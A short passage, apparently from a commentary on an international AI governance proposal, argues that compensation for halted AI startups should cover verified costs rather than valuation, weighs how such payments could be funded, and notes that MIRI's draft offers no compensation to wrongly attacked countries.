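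The payment should cover a company's verified costs, not its valuation. The startup in the worked case would receive $30 million for its three idle months. If the authority paid according to valuation, the founder of a company valued at $5 billion with no working method would want officials to close it. Paying from its own budget would also make the authority bear the cost of its mistakes, though a small budget might deter it from stopping a dangerous project. A levy on large developers could fund compensation without that side effect.

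None of this would help a country that others had attacked by mistake. MIRI's draft lets the council act against a member that used force without good reason, but does not list compensation as a remedy.
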